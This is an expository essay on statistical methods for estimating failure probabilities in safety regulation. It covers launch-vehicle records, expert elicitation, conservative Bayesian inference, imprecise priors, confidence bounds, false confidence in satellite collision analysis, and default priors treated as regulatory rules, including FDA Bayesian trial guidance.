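New launch vehicles have failed significantly more often in their early flights than probabilistic risk assessments predicted, as Cross and Vesely (2018) of NASA report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. These assessments, which nuclear analysts also use, examine a rocket's own design part by part, and an engineer might prefer them to a grade based on other developers' rockets. But they typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed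 many of the faults. They leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, installation mistakes, and faults that appear only when the whole system runs together. For an average vehicle, the failure probability on the first flight can be ten times its mature value.

This finding is the best empirical argument for track records in this field, because a past failure counts whether or not any analyst had thought of its cause. In the slides for their talk, Cross and Vesely recall that the agencies involved regarded historical launches as the best predictor for new vehicles. (Their paper states the gap between prediction and experience without listing the two side by side for each vehicle, so it is hard to judge how much the gap varied.)

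Cross and Vesely also used engineering detail. They counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights by experienced developers, or about one in ten, and then worked out how often each type of component had caused a failure. For a hypothetical rocket with two stages, five liquid engines and two solid motors, these component rates gave a total failure probability of 0.134, which is higher than average because the rocket is more complex than average. If the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment had already flown on other vehicles, the assessor could treat them as if they had completed five flights, which lowered the total to about 0.09.

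To join this estimate to an engineering model, they used a weighted average,

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f pₑ,

where p₀ is the model's figure for a mature vehicle, pₑ is the figure from early flights, and f falls from 1 to 0 as the design matures. History supplies pₑ, but somebody has to choose f. The authors want documented reasons for that choice, such as extra tests or fixes for known failures, and they warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

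### Asking experts

Deciding how much credit a design deserves requires expert judgement. The FAA guide permits expert opinion, case by case, for vehicles with fewer than two flights, and lets the agency adjust later estimates for reasons such as corrective action or poor quality control. The final failure probability must stay within the confidence limits of the vehicle's record. After two failures in eight flights, for example, it cannot be below 0.10 or above 0.46.

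Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for turning what experts know into a probability distribution. The organiser defines the quantity precisely enough that all the experts understand it the same way. Each expert then gives a median and two outer values, usually the 5th and 95th percentiles, and explains their reasoning. Methods differ mainly in how they combine the answers. In the Delphi method, experts see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the Sheffield method, they discuss the evidence and agree on the distribution that a rational outsider would hold after listening to them.

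Roger Cooke's classical model weights the experts by performance instead. Each expert also answers seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. A well-calibrated expert's true values should fall below the 5th percentile 5 per cent of the time, between the 5th and the median 45 per cent, between the median and the 95th 45 per cent, and above that 5 per cent. If sᵢ is the share that actually fell in each range, pᵢ the share that should have, and N the number of questions, the organiser calculates

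2N Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/pᵢ).

If an expert is calibrated and answers many questions, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and five true values fall in each range, instead of the ideal 1, 9, 9 and 1. The statistic is about 20.4 and the score about 0.0001, so this expert would have almost no influence. Among calibrated experts, those with narrower distributions get more weight.

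Tests of this kind have mostly found overconfidence. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the early experiments in 1982 and found that when people gave ranges that should have contained the truth 98 per cent of the time, the ranges often missed it in more than a fifth of cases. Specialist knowledge does not reliably help. In 1976 Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven eminent geotechnical engineers to give a range with an even chance of containing the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail. None of the seven ranges contained the true height. Weather forecasters do much better when they give probabilities of rain, and a likely reason is that they forecast constantly and soon learn whether they were right.

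People who assess catastrophic failures get hardly any such feedback. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two were lost. The engineers were close to the truth, but an outsider in 1985 would have needed a reason to believe them over the managers.

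Cooke's seed questions are meant to provide such a reason. He and Louis Goossens reported in 2008 on 45 studies in which performance weighting generally did better than giving all experts the same weight. Robert Clemen objected that the researchers had scored the panels on the same questions that set the weights. When Abigail Colson and Cooke later tested the weights on questions that had been held back, performance weighting still did better in most studies. These results support using the method for quantities like those in the seed questions, but they are much weaker support for using it to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, because events that rare can't be observed often enough to score experts on them. An expert may be well calibrated about valve wear without knowing how often the whole protection system will fail.

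### Which class does a system belong to?

The main objection to track records is that every system belongs to many classes with different failure rates. The choice of class therefore determines the prior, and an assessor who wants a low figure can look for a favourable class. The launch data support this objection. The table applies the guide's formula to five records, each of which an analyst could defend as a starting point for some new rocket.

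| Reference class | Failures | Failure rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with no earlier success (FAA guide) | 8 in 11 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| All new operators with new vehicles (FAA draft) | 19 in 67 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Worst group of those operators (FAA draft) | 10 in 14 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Experienced developers (FAA guide) | 5 in 18 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Experienced developers (Cross and Vesely) | 15 in 151 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

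The last two rows have nearly the same label, but their baselines differ by a factor of three. The guide used worldwide launches up to 2002. Cross and Vesely listed American vehicles up to 2017, required at least five earlier successes, and counted a vehicle with a significant modification, such as a different set of strap-on boosters, as new. Each of these choices is reasonable, but counting modified vehicles as new probably lowers the failure rate, since a modified Delta rocket is less novel than a first design.

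The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases, and his advice does not settle how much data to give up for more relevance. Still, the objection is weaker than it may seem, because adopting the Jeffreys prior instead of choosing a class is also a choice. For rockets, that prior gives a failure probability of 1/2, far above the failure rate of any experienced group in the table. The classes' estimates of a new rocket's failure rate also all fall between a tenth and three quarters, which is enough to rule out one in 100,000.

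One reply is to include several classes and weight them by similarity. The draft circular gives each past flight a weight between 0 (not at all similar) and 1 (equivalent), with a lower weight if the similarity is uncertain. A simple method is to multiply each past failure and success by its weight before adding it to the prior. For example, a regulator might start from the Jeffreys prior, add the group with 10 failures in 14 flights, and then see the new vehicle succeed twice. The estimated probability of failure is then 10.5/17, or 0.62, if the group has full weight. It falls to 0.55 at a weight of one half, 0.34 at one tenth, and 0.17 if the group is ignored. Weighting avoids having to include or exclude a class entirely, but the estimate still depends heavily on the chosen weights.

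Hierarchical models estimate this number from the data. They assume each vehicle has its own failure probability, drawn from a shared distribution such as Beta(a, b), and they estimate a and b from the records of all the vehicles. The ratio a/(a + b) is the average failure probability in the group. The sum a + b measures how alike the vehicles are, and it equals the number of imaginary flights the group contributes to the estimate for a new vehicle. If the average is 0.3 and the sum is 4, two successes bring the estimate for a new vehicle down to 1.2/6, or 0.20. If the vehicles are so alike that the sum is 40, two successes bring it down only to 12/42, or 0.29. Valen Johnson, a statistician who reviewed the 2005 guide for the FAA and the Air Force, developed a hierarchical approach to launch failures as part of the review.

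The assessor can estimate a + b from the data only if some vehicles have flown more than once. If every vehicle flew only once, all pairs of a and b with the same ratio would make the record equally probable, and the assessor could not tell from the data how alike the vehicles were. With several flights each, failures that cluster in a few vehicles indicate large differences between them. The method still needs a default prior, because the assessor must choose one for a and b. That choice has little effect with hundreds of vehicles and many failures, but it can have a large effect with 11 launches. The assessor must also decide which vehicles to include in the model.

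Rockets suit this approach because they fail often. Suppose instead that 100 similar control systems have each run for 10,000 hours without a failure. At a target rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the expected number of failures in those million hours is only 0.001, so even the pooled record is a thousand times too short to expect one failure. For AI catastrophes that have never happened, assessors also disagree about which past events belong in the reference class.

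## The views that reject a single prior

A prior built from a formal rule or from the record of similar systems gives an exact weight to every range of the failure probability p. This includes the range between one in a million and one in 100,000, where few experts would claim to have an opinion and a thousand uses without a failure barely help distinguish one value from another. Some statisticians conclude that an assessor should not supply weights that nobody can defend. The assessor can instead commit to one or two probabilities and assume the worst about the rest of the distribution, carry a whole set of priors through the calculation, or do without a prior.

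### The least favourable prior

Engineers were already using this kind of cautious reasoning when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The software in its protection system originally needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁴. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and that regulators accepted 10⁻³ after reviewing the whole plant. At one stage the argument seems to have been that people were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such an argument is sound, using a method now called conservative Bayesian inference.

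Suppose the assessor of the thousand-use system will say only that p is at or below 1 in 10,000 with 90 per cent probability. Many priors fit this statement, and before any testing the worst of them puts 90 per cent probability on p = 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10 per cent on p = 1, a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next use is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.10009, nearly all of which comes from the 10 per cent doubt. To bring that chance down to 1 in 1,000 on prior belief alone, an expert would need to be 99.91 per cent confident that p is at or below 1 in 10,000, which is more than anyone at Sizewell could have defended.

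Failure-free evidence changes the result because a system with p = 1 could not have produced it. Let y be the stated value, x the doubt about it, and n the number of uses without failure. The posterior mean is E[p(1 − p)ⁿ]/E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where E is an average over the prior. This is at least some number c exactly when

E[(p − c)(1 − p)ⁿ] ≥ 0.

Each bit of prior weight contributes separately to this average, so the worst prior places each bit where (p − c)(1 − p)ⁿ is as large as the assessor's statement allows. That expression rises until p = (1 + nc)/(n + 1) and then falls. Since the worst-case mean is at least y, the peak lies above y. The weight 1 − x, which has to stay at or below y, therefore goes to y itself, and the weight x goes to the peak, which we can call z. The worst prior has just these two points, and the worst-case mean is the c that solves

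(1 − x)(y − c)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(z − c)(1 − z)ⁿ = 0, with z = (1 + nc)/(n + 1).

For y = 0.0001, x = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the solution is c = 0.00014, and z is about 0.0011, or one failure in 880 uses. A system with that failure rate has a 32 per cent chance of completing the thousand uses without failing. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test, and a better one would add less to the estimate. Passing the test lowers the probability of the bad case from 10 per cent to just under 4 per cent.

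This one modest judgement lowered the worst-case figure from about one in ten to one in 7,000, and nobody had to describe the shape of a distribution. With a long record, the worst case is approximately y + 0.04/n at 90 per cent confidence and y + 0.004/n at 99 per cent. The second term, which allows for doubt, shrinks as the record grows, but y does not, because the worst prior puts no weight below it. Our regulator wants one failure in a million, so an assessor who has committed only to 1 in 10,000 will never reach that target, however long the system runs.

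An assessor can get below that floor by stating a stronger prior belief. With 90 per cent confidence in 1 in 10 million, about 44,000 clean uses would bring the worst case down to the regulator's limit, compared with nearly a million under the uniform prior. The conservative method requires far less testing than the standard default in this example because the assessor has assumed most of the answer. The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated. Experts tend to be overconfident, as we have seen, and the method does not protect against that.

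Bishop and colleagues thought that experts would find it easier to defend assigning some probability to the system having no faults at all instead. A simple program with a formal proof of correctness might be perfect, but it is hard to see what evidence would support 90 per cent confidence in 1 in 10 million for a program known to have faults. Suppose the assessor splits the 90 per cent into 50 per cent for p = 0 and 40 per cent for values above zero and up to 1 in 10,000. After the thousand uses, the worst case is about 0.00008, already below the old floor, and it keeps falling towards zero as the record grows.

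### What happens after a failure

Most published solutions covered special cases until Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved a general case in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Their assessor can give probabilities for any number of ranges of p, and the record can contain failures. They assess the probability that the next m uses all succeed. The worst prior again puts each range's probability at a single point, which is found by solving a set of equations.

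They used the result to measure how much a full prior contributes beyond the few probabilities that an assessor might defend. They kept the weights that the uniform prior gives to three ranges (up to 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) and let everything else vary. Reaching a 99 per cent probability of 46 further uses without failure takes 4,602 clean uses with the full uniform prior, but 46,861 with only the three weights. The full prior therefore cuts the required testing by about nine tenths, and all of that reduction comes from its exact shape within the ranges, which nobody chose on evidence. If the record contains one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The ratio then stays between five and six as failures accumulate, so the prior's shape still matters after nine failures.

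The running example also has a weakness, because if one of the thousand uses had failed, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use would be 1. The assessor's statement allows the 90 per cent to sit at exactly p = 0, which a single failure rules out. All the remaining weight is then above 1 in 10,000, where the statement allows it to be arbitrarily close to p = 1, and no later run of successes can lower the worst case. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the method can only reflect what the assessor was willing to say. To avoid it, the assessor needs at least three ranges, with some probability that the system is very good but not perfect. Assessors should settle these ranges and probabilities before testing begins, since any added after a failure will look as if they were chosen to improve the result.

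The worst prior also depends on the question. For the next use, it places the doubtful 10 per cent at about 0.0011. For the next thousand uses, it places it at about 0.0008, and the worst-case chance that all of them succeed is 0.881. Raising the next-use figure to the thousandth power gives 0.870, which is lower than any prior allowed by the statement can give. A safety case that makes several claims therefore needs a separate calculation for each. All these figures assume that uses are independent. Some conservative methods, such as those in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), drop this assumption, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

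### Why some commitment is unavoidable

One way to try to avoid committing to a prior is to consider every possible prior at once. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) sets out the strongest argument for this as a description of ignorance, which comes from the statistician Peter Walley. An ignorant person should treat the possibilities symmetrically, as Laplace did, and the probability of an event should not depend on how finely someone divides up the alternatives. Equal weights fail the second requirement, since the probability of life around Sirius was 1/2 on one list of possibilities and 1/3 on another. Walley proved that the only coherent model that meets both requirements is the "vacuous" model, which gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. No single distribution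 can do this, so on Walley's account no single prior can express ignorance.

A person who starts from the vacuous model can never learn anything. For every value of p between 0 and 1, the set of all priors includes one that puts its whole weight on that value, and Bayes' rule cannot change that prior. Even after a billion uses, the posterior means still cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

Banning dogmatic priors does not solve the problem. Consider a prior that rules out no value of p but spreads a weight of only 10⁻³⁰⁰ evenly over all values and puts the rest on p = 1/2. A system that fails half the time would get through a thousand uses without failure with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet after such a record the posterior still gives p = 1/2 a weight of about 99 per cent. For any longer record, the set contains a prior that is even slower to respond to data. To learn from data, the assessor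 must exclude priors that respond too slowly, and choosing the cutoff is a substantive commitment, though it may be a reasonable one. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) treats the vacuous case as mainly of technical and historical interest, because investigators rarely know so little about what they study.

### Walley's imprecise beta model

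Walley's own solution limits stubbornness with a single number. For a system that either fails or succeeds, his imprecise Dirichlet model reduces to the set of all priors

Beta(st, s(1 − t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1.

Here t is the prior mean and s is the number of imaginary uses, which is the same for every prior in the set. Before any data the chance of failure on the next use can be anything from 0 to 1, as ignorance seems to require. After k failures in n uses, the posterior mean under each prior is (k + st)/(n + s), so the set gives a range from

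k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

With the usual choice, s = 2, a thousand uses without failure give estimates from 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.002. At the upper end, both imaginary uses count as failures. The uniform prior is the member with t = 1/2, and its estimate of 1/1,002 is the midpoint of the range.

The width of the range shows how far the estimate could move if the assessor changed t, which a single default prior hides. The range narrows as the record grows, and s controls how fast. With s = 1 its upper end would be about 0.001, and with s = 10 about 0.01. No principle fixes s, and *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the choice of 2 as controversial. The paper deals with failures that disable several redundant components at once, and concludes that with s = 2 the estimate responds too quickly to new data when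 a type of failure has never occurred. For example, if engineers expect one failure in 1,000 uses, then t = 0.001, and after only ten clean uses the estimate falls to 0.002/12, or one in 6,000. But a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would nearly always pass ten, so those ten uses should hardly have changed the estimate.

Piatti and colleagues found a more serious problem, which arises if the test equipment has even a tiny chance of recording a failure as a success. Walley's set contains priors with almost all their weight near p = 1. Clean uses normally shift that weight to lower values, because a system that always fails cannot succeed. With recording errors, however, a system with p = 1 has a tiny but nonzero probability of producing the whole clean record. Some priors in the set are concentrated enough near p = 1 to offset that tiny probability, so the upper end of the range returns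 to 1 and stays there however many clean uses are recorded. With a single prior, a tiny recording error makes only a tiny difference. Since no real test has a perfect observer, users of Walley's model have to pretend that theirs does or exclude more priors.

Even when the model works as intended, it may not lead to a decision. A range from 0 to 0.002 includes the regulator's limit of one in a million, so the model neither supports a licence nor rules one out. The lower end stays at zero until a failure occurs, and the upper end falls to the limit only after 1,999,998 uses without one. A regulator who has to decide sooner needs an additional rule, and the obvious one is to act on the upper end. Conservative Bayesian inference does this with its own set of priors, and Salako and Muhammad describe their method as a case of choosing the action whose worst expected outcome is best. But a regulator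 who always uses the upper end of Walley's range reports (k + 2)/(n + 2), the same number as a pessimist who starts with two imaginary failures. The set of priors makes the regulator's caution explicit, but the decision still depends on one extreme prior.

### Bounds without a prior

Frequentists avoid the whole question by attaching probabilities to procedures and not to the unknown p. A 95 per cent confidence bound comes from a procedure that, whatever the true p, gives a bound at or above it in at least 95 per cent of repetitions. For a record without failures the calculation takes one line. A system with failure probability p survives n uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

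n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, log(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand clean uses, the bound is about 0.003. If the true p were higher than that, the chance of a thousand clean uses would have been less than 5 per cent.

The uniform prior gave the same figure to the nearest thousandth, and the two methods generally give similar results. Bishop and colleagues quote 4,602 failure-free demands as enough for 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, which is the number for a uniform prior. Without a prior, it is 4,603. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior concludes that p is below 0.003 with 95 per cent probability, whereas a frequentist concludes only that the method rarely gives a bound that is too low, and assigns no probability to this particular bound being right.

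Confidence bounds are harder to use as inputs to a larger calculation. Suppose a protection system fails if any one of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed a thousand uses without failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.003 on its failure probability. Adding the ten bounds gives 0.03. But the chance that all ten records are clean is at most exp(−1000q), where q is the sum of the ten failure probabilities, so the combined record supports a bound of 0.003 on q. Adding the bounds therefore exaggerates the risk tenfold. An analyst can add posterior means, but must calculate a new confidence bound from the joint record for each new combination of parts. The analyst also cannot get an expected loss, the kind of figure that launch regulators limit, by multiplying a confidence bound by the number of deaths expected from a failure.

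The bound also depends only on the test results. After a thousand clean uses, it is 0.003 both for a shutdown program with a formal proof and for one that nobody has reviewed. A regulator can consider the other evidence informally, but then nobody states how it was weighed.

### False confidence

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that posterior probabilities can be systematically misleading. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) give the example of satellite operators, who must decide whether to move a satellite when tracking data suggest that another object will pass close to it. The operators estimate how close the two objects will come and calculate a probability of collision. As the tracking data get worse, this probability rises at first if the best estimate is a miss, but it eventually falls, which makes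 the satellite seem safer.

The case in which the best estimate is a direct hit shows what happens. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard deviation of the tracking error in each of the two directions that matter. With a flat prior on position, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the estimate, and the probability of a collision is

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

If S equals R, this is 0.39. If S is ten times R, it is 0.005, and if S is a hundred times R, it is 0.00005. The probability falls because the collision region is a disc of fixed size, and a wider distribution puts less probability inside it. Any other estimate of the distance would give a lower probability. So when S is ten times R, an operator will always be at least 99.5 per cent sure that the satellite is safe, even when it is about to be hit. Ratios above ten are normal, because tracking errors are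 usually hundreds of metres and satellites are a few metres across.

Operators can respond by treating even small collision probabilities as serious. A NASA team treats anything above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would flag 91 per cent of head-on collisions when the tracking error (S) is ten times the objects' combined radius (R), and 65 per cent when it is twenty times. Above a ratio of about 34 it would flag none, because no data could produce a probability that high. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, that ratio corresponds to a tracking error of 170 metres.

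Their false confidence theorem generalises the example. Suppose a method turns data into a posterior with a bounded, continuous density. Then for any true value of the parameter, and for any level of belief and any frequency below 100 per cent, there is a false proposition to which the method will assign at least that level of belief with at least that frequency. The proof starts with a height that the posterior density stays below with the required frequency. A region around the true value can be made small enough that its volume times this height is at most, say, 1 per cent. Whenever the density stays below that height, the region's posterior probability is at most 1 per cent, so the false proposition that the true value lies outside the region gets at least 99 per cent. More data would require a smaller region but would not affect the argument.

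Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to one. When the data are poor, an operator should not believe strongly in a collision, but additivity turns this lack of belief into a strong belief in safety. They propose that a method should assign 99 per cent belief to a false proposition at most 1 per cent of the time, and likewise for other levels. Confidence regions meet this standard if a 99 per cent region gives 99 per cent belief to any proposition that is true throughout the region, and no belief to any other. Both "collision" and "no collision" can then get zero belief.

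For satellites, this means drawing an uncertainty ellipsoid around each predicted position and moving the satellite whenever the two ellipsoids come within R of each other. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, at most about 0.23 per cent of encounters would end in collision, as long as the tracking errors are normal and unbiased. Worse data enlarge the ellipsoids, so satellites manoeuvre more often and use more fuel, although operators can often shrink the ellipsoids first by collecting more data.

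### Is the fault in the prior?

Many statisticians have found the theorem unimpressive because the false proposition in the proof only excludes a tiny region around the truth, and nobody would ask about that region without already knowing the answer. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of some such proposition is in a sense obvious, but he shows that the problem extends to propositions of practical interest. Suppose the parameter is a point in a plane at distance 1 from the origin, and we measure each coordinate with a standard error of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the distance exceeds 1 is above 0.6 whatever the data, although the true distance is exactly 1. More generally, he proves that the problem affects claims that a parameter lies outside a region that curves away from the true value,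 as the collision disc does. Claims that the parameter lies on one side of a straight line are unaffected in his model.

The regulator's question, whether p is below a limit, is one-sided too. But because p cannot be negative, the acceptable region is a very short interval at the edge of the range. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the true p is half that, so the system complies. It will almost certainly survive a thousand uses, and the uniform prior will then give 99.9 per cent probability to the false claim that it breaches the limit, which keeps a good system out of use. With a prior that is flat in the logarithm of p, from 10⁻⁹ to 1, the error is in the dangerous direction. If p is ten times the limit, a clean record over the same thousand uses is 99 per cent likely, and the posterior probability that the system complies is then about 52 per cent. So false confidence does arise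 for failure probabilities, and its direction depends on the prior.

This supports the most common Bayesian reply, that the fault lies in the default prior and not in the use of probability. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, trace the satellite problem to a flat prior on position. There is more area far away than close by, so this prior favours large distances before any data arrive. In a 2015 blog post, *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities…*, the statistician Andrew Gelman complained more broadly that such probabilities tend to be too strong. Martin himself accepts in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real, but he denies that a default prior can avoid it.

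Suppose the prior in the satellite case is real, so that close encounters are in fact spread evenly over an area much larger than the tracking error, and suppose S is ten times R. About one in 200 of the encounters that the data show as direct hits will then end in a collision, so "99.5 per cent safe" accurately describes that group. Balch and colleagues look only at encounters that will end in a collision, and for those the same statement is always misleading. Both calculations are correct. A Bayesian operator who accepts the 0.5 per cent collision risk would still move the satellite if losing it cost more than 200 manoeuvres. This operator does not need a threshold that catches a constant share of collisions, because they are trying to reduce total losses.

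A real prior would also limit the effect of poor data. As tracking gets worse, the probability of collision should approach the share of all encounters that end in collision. For objects with a combined radius of five metres, passing at random within a kilometre of each other, that share is one in 40,000. With the flat prior over an infinite plane, the probability falls towards zero instead. Experienced analysts know about this problem and, according to Cunen and colleagues, use the collision probability to identify dangerous encounters, not as a guarantee of safety.

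Cunen and colleagues prefer a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but comes from confidence bounds at every level. In one of their examples, two satellites collide if they pass within 2 units of each other, the measured distance is 5, and the standard error is 2.5. The flat prior gives a collision probability of just under 5 per cent, while the confidence distribution gives 22 per cent. The confidence distribution also assigns about 13.5 per cent to a distance of exactly zero, which is hard to accept as a belief about two satellites. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) points out that this point mass is useful because the false confidence theorem assumes a bounded density and so does not apply. Balch and colleagues acknowledge the old Bayesian complaint that methods with good error rates can give counterintuitive answers in particular cases.

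For satellites, the choice between these approaches could eventually be based on data, because encounters are frequent and operators can count how they end. But an assessor of a new kind of reactor software has no comparable set of systems to estimate a prior from. Bayesians defend their probabilities as right on average, but in this case the average is over systems that nobody has observed.

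## The view that a default is a regulatory rule

If nobody can show that a default prior describes real systems or real ignorance, a regulator can adopt it as a rule without claiming that it does. A court that presumes a defendant innocent is settling who must bring evidence and what happens if nobody does, not estimating what share of defendants are innocent. A default prior can settle the same questions for a risky system. It can also settle how much evidence is enough, which the presumption of danger at the start of a safety case leaves open. Jeffreys was close to this position when he suggested choosing priors by international agreement.

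On this view, a default should be judged by its effects when everyone has to follow it, and the prior need not be true. Like any prior fixed in advance, a default makes developers' figures comparable and harder to manipulate. Any such rule will cause mistakes, so regulators should choose one whose mistakes do the least harm. An applicant with good evidence should also be able to displace the default. The fixed failure figures that the FAA proposed and then withdrew did not allow this for a rocket's first 15 flights.

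### A prior as a test to pass

Suppose a regulator approves a system once its posterior mean failure probability is under 1 in 1,000. With a Beta(a, b) prior and n uses without failure, the mean is a/(a + b + n), so the system passes when

n > 1000a − a − b.

This takes 999 clean uses under the uniform prior (a = b = 1) and 500 under the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2). Because b hardly affects the result, the test needs about 1,000 clean uses for each imaginary failure. A regulator who wanted about 2,000 clean uses could also work backwards and adopt two imaginary failures, the pessimistic end of Walley's set of priors.

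| True failure probability | Chance of passing 500 uses (Jeffreys) | Chance of passing 999 uses (uniform) | Chance of passing 1,999 uses (two imaginary failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 in 500 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.004% |

A system with a true failure rate of 2 in 1,000 uses, twice the limit, has a chance of passing of about 14 per cent under the uniform prior and 37 per cent under the Jeffreys prior. An engineer can check these figures without having an opinion about what the priors mean.

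The table assumes that the first failure ends the test. If the developer may instead continue until the posterior mean falls under the limit, each failure only adds 1,000 uses to the total required. Let q be the bad system's chance of eventually passing under the uniform prior, which requires completing a stretch of 1,000 uses and any further stretches that its failures add. The system fails about twice per stretch on average, and each failure adds another stretch, so q = exp(2(q − 1)), which gives q = 0.20, or 20 per cent. Under the Jeffreys prior the first stretch is half as long, so the chance is the square root of q, or 45 per cent. To resist manipulation, a rule therefore has to fix both the prior and when testing stops.

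### What the mistakes cost

The uniform prior looks better in the third row of the table and worse in the first, where it turns away about twice as many good systems. To choose between the two, a regulator needs to know what each mistake costs. Let A be the cost of approving a bad system, which fails once in 500 uses, and R the cost of refusing a good one, which fails once in 10,000. If a share h of applicants are bad, the expected loss per applicant from a test of n uses is

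hA(0.998)ⁿ + (1 − h)R(1 − 0.9999ⁿ).

Lengthening the test from 500 uses to 999 cuts wrong approvals by 23 percentage points and adds 4.6 points of wrong refusals. If one applicant in 20 is bad, the uniform prior is the better rule when a wrong approval is more than about 3.8 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. For an emergency ventilator in an epidemic, this ratio might well be lower, and the regulator should then use the Jeffreys prior. For a reactor, it is presumably much higher. At a ratio of 100, a test of about 2,450 uses minimizes the loss. That corresponds to a prior of nearly two and a half imaginary failures, which nobody would derive from a principle of ignorance.

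This calculation needs h, the share of bad applicants, which is also a prior. It moves the regulator's uncertainty from the individual system to the population of applicants, where past decisions may provide some evidence.

A stricter Bayesian would put the costs only in the threshold, not in the prior. A regulator who uses the Jeffreys prior but requires a posterior mean under 1 in 2,000 will approve a system after 1,000 clean uses, which is nearly the same test as the uniform prior with the original limit. Regulators using these two tests would make nearly the same decisions about clean records but publish failure probabilities that differ by about a factor of two.

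### Priors in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, treats some priors as parts of a test and others as statements about the evidence. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is draft guidance for companies that want to base the main analysis of a trial on Bayes' rule. In a conventional trial, the company normally has to use a test that a drug with no effect would pass at most 2.5 per cent of the time. In a Bayesian trial, success usually means that

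Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the posterior probability required.

One way to choose c is to simulate the trial many times for a drug with no effect and adjust c until only 2.5 per cent of the simulated trials succeed. The FDA calls this calibration. Suppose a is zero and two companies each run a trial that estimates the effect with a standard error of 1. The first company uses a flat prior and c = 0.975, so its trial succeeds if the estimate is above 1.96, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time for a drug with no effect. The second uses a sceptical prior, a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With the same c, its trial would need an estimate above 2.77, and a drug with no effect would succeed only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Calibration therefore lowers the second company's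 c to 0.917, which brings its cutoff back to 1.96. The two priors now lead to the same decision on every possible result, but at the cutoff the first company reports a 97.5 per cent probability that its drug works and the second reports 91.7 per cent.

The prior has more influence when a company checks results during the trial and may stop early. According to the FDA, a sceptical prior can then replace a stricter decision rule, because it offsets lucky early results. Here the agency accepts a prior purely for its effect on the error rate.

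The FDA does not prescribe a default prior. It divides priors into classes and asks for more justification when a prior uses more outside evidence. Noninformative and minimally informative priors express general uncertainty, and the agency does not prefer any one method of constructing them. It warns that when data are scarce, these priors can put weight on values known to be unlikely and strongly affect the estimate. Sceptical priors express doubt about large effects, for example because several closely related drugs have failed. Informative priors borrow from earlier studies. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, used an informative prior to combine their final trial with an earlier trial of the same product.

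If a company used all its adult data as the prior for a trial in children, the drug would often meet the usual criterion before any child enrolled, making the trial almost pointless. Companies therefore give borrowed data less weight. One method counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one, much like the similarity weights for past rocket launches. Other methods automatically reduce the weight of the earlier data when the new results disagree with it.

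Companies must also show how the prior would perform if it were wrong. For a trial without calibration, the FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the true effects in simulated trials. The company should include pessimistic design priors and, if it borrows data, the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. It submits the simulation code with the results. After the real trial, it repeats the analysis with other reasonable priors, including ones that borrow more or less, and reports how far the conclusions change.

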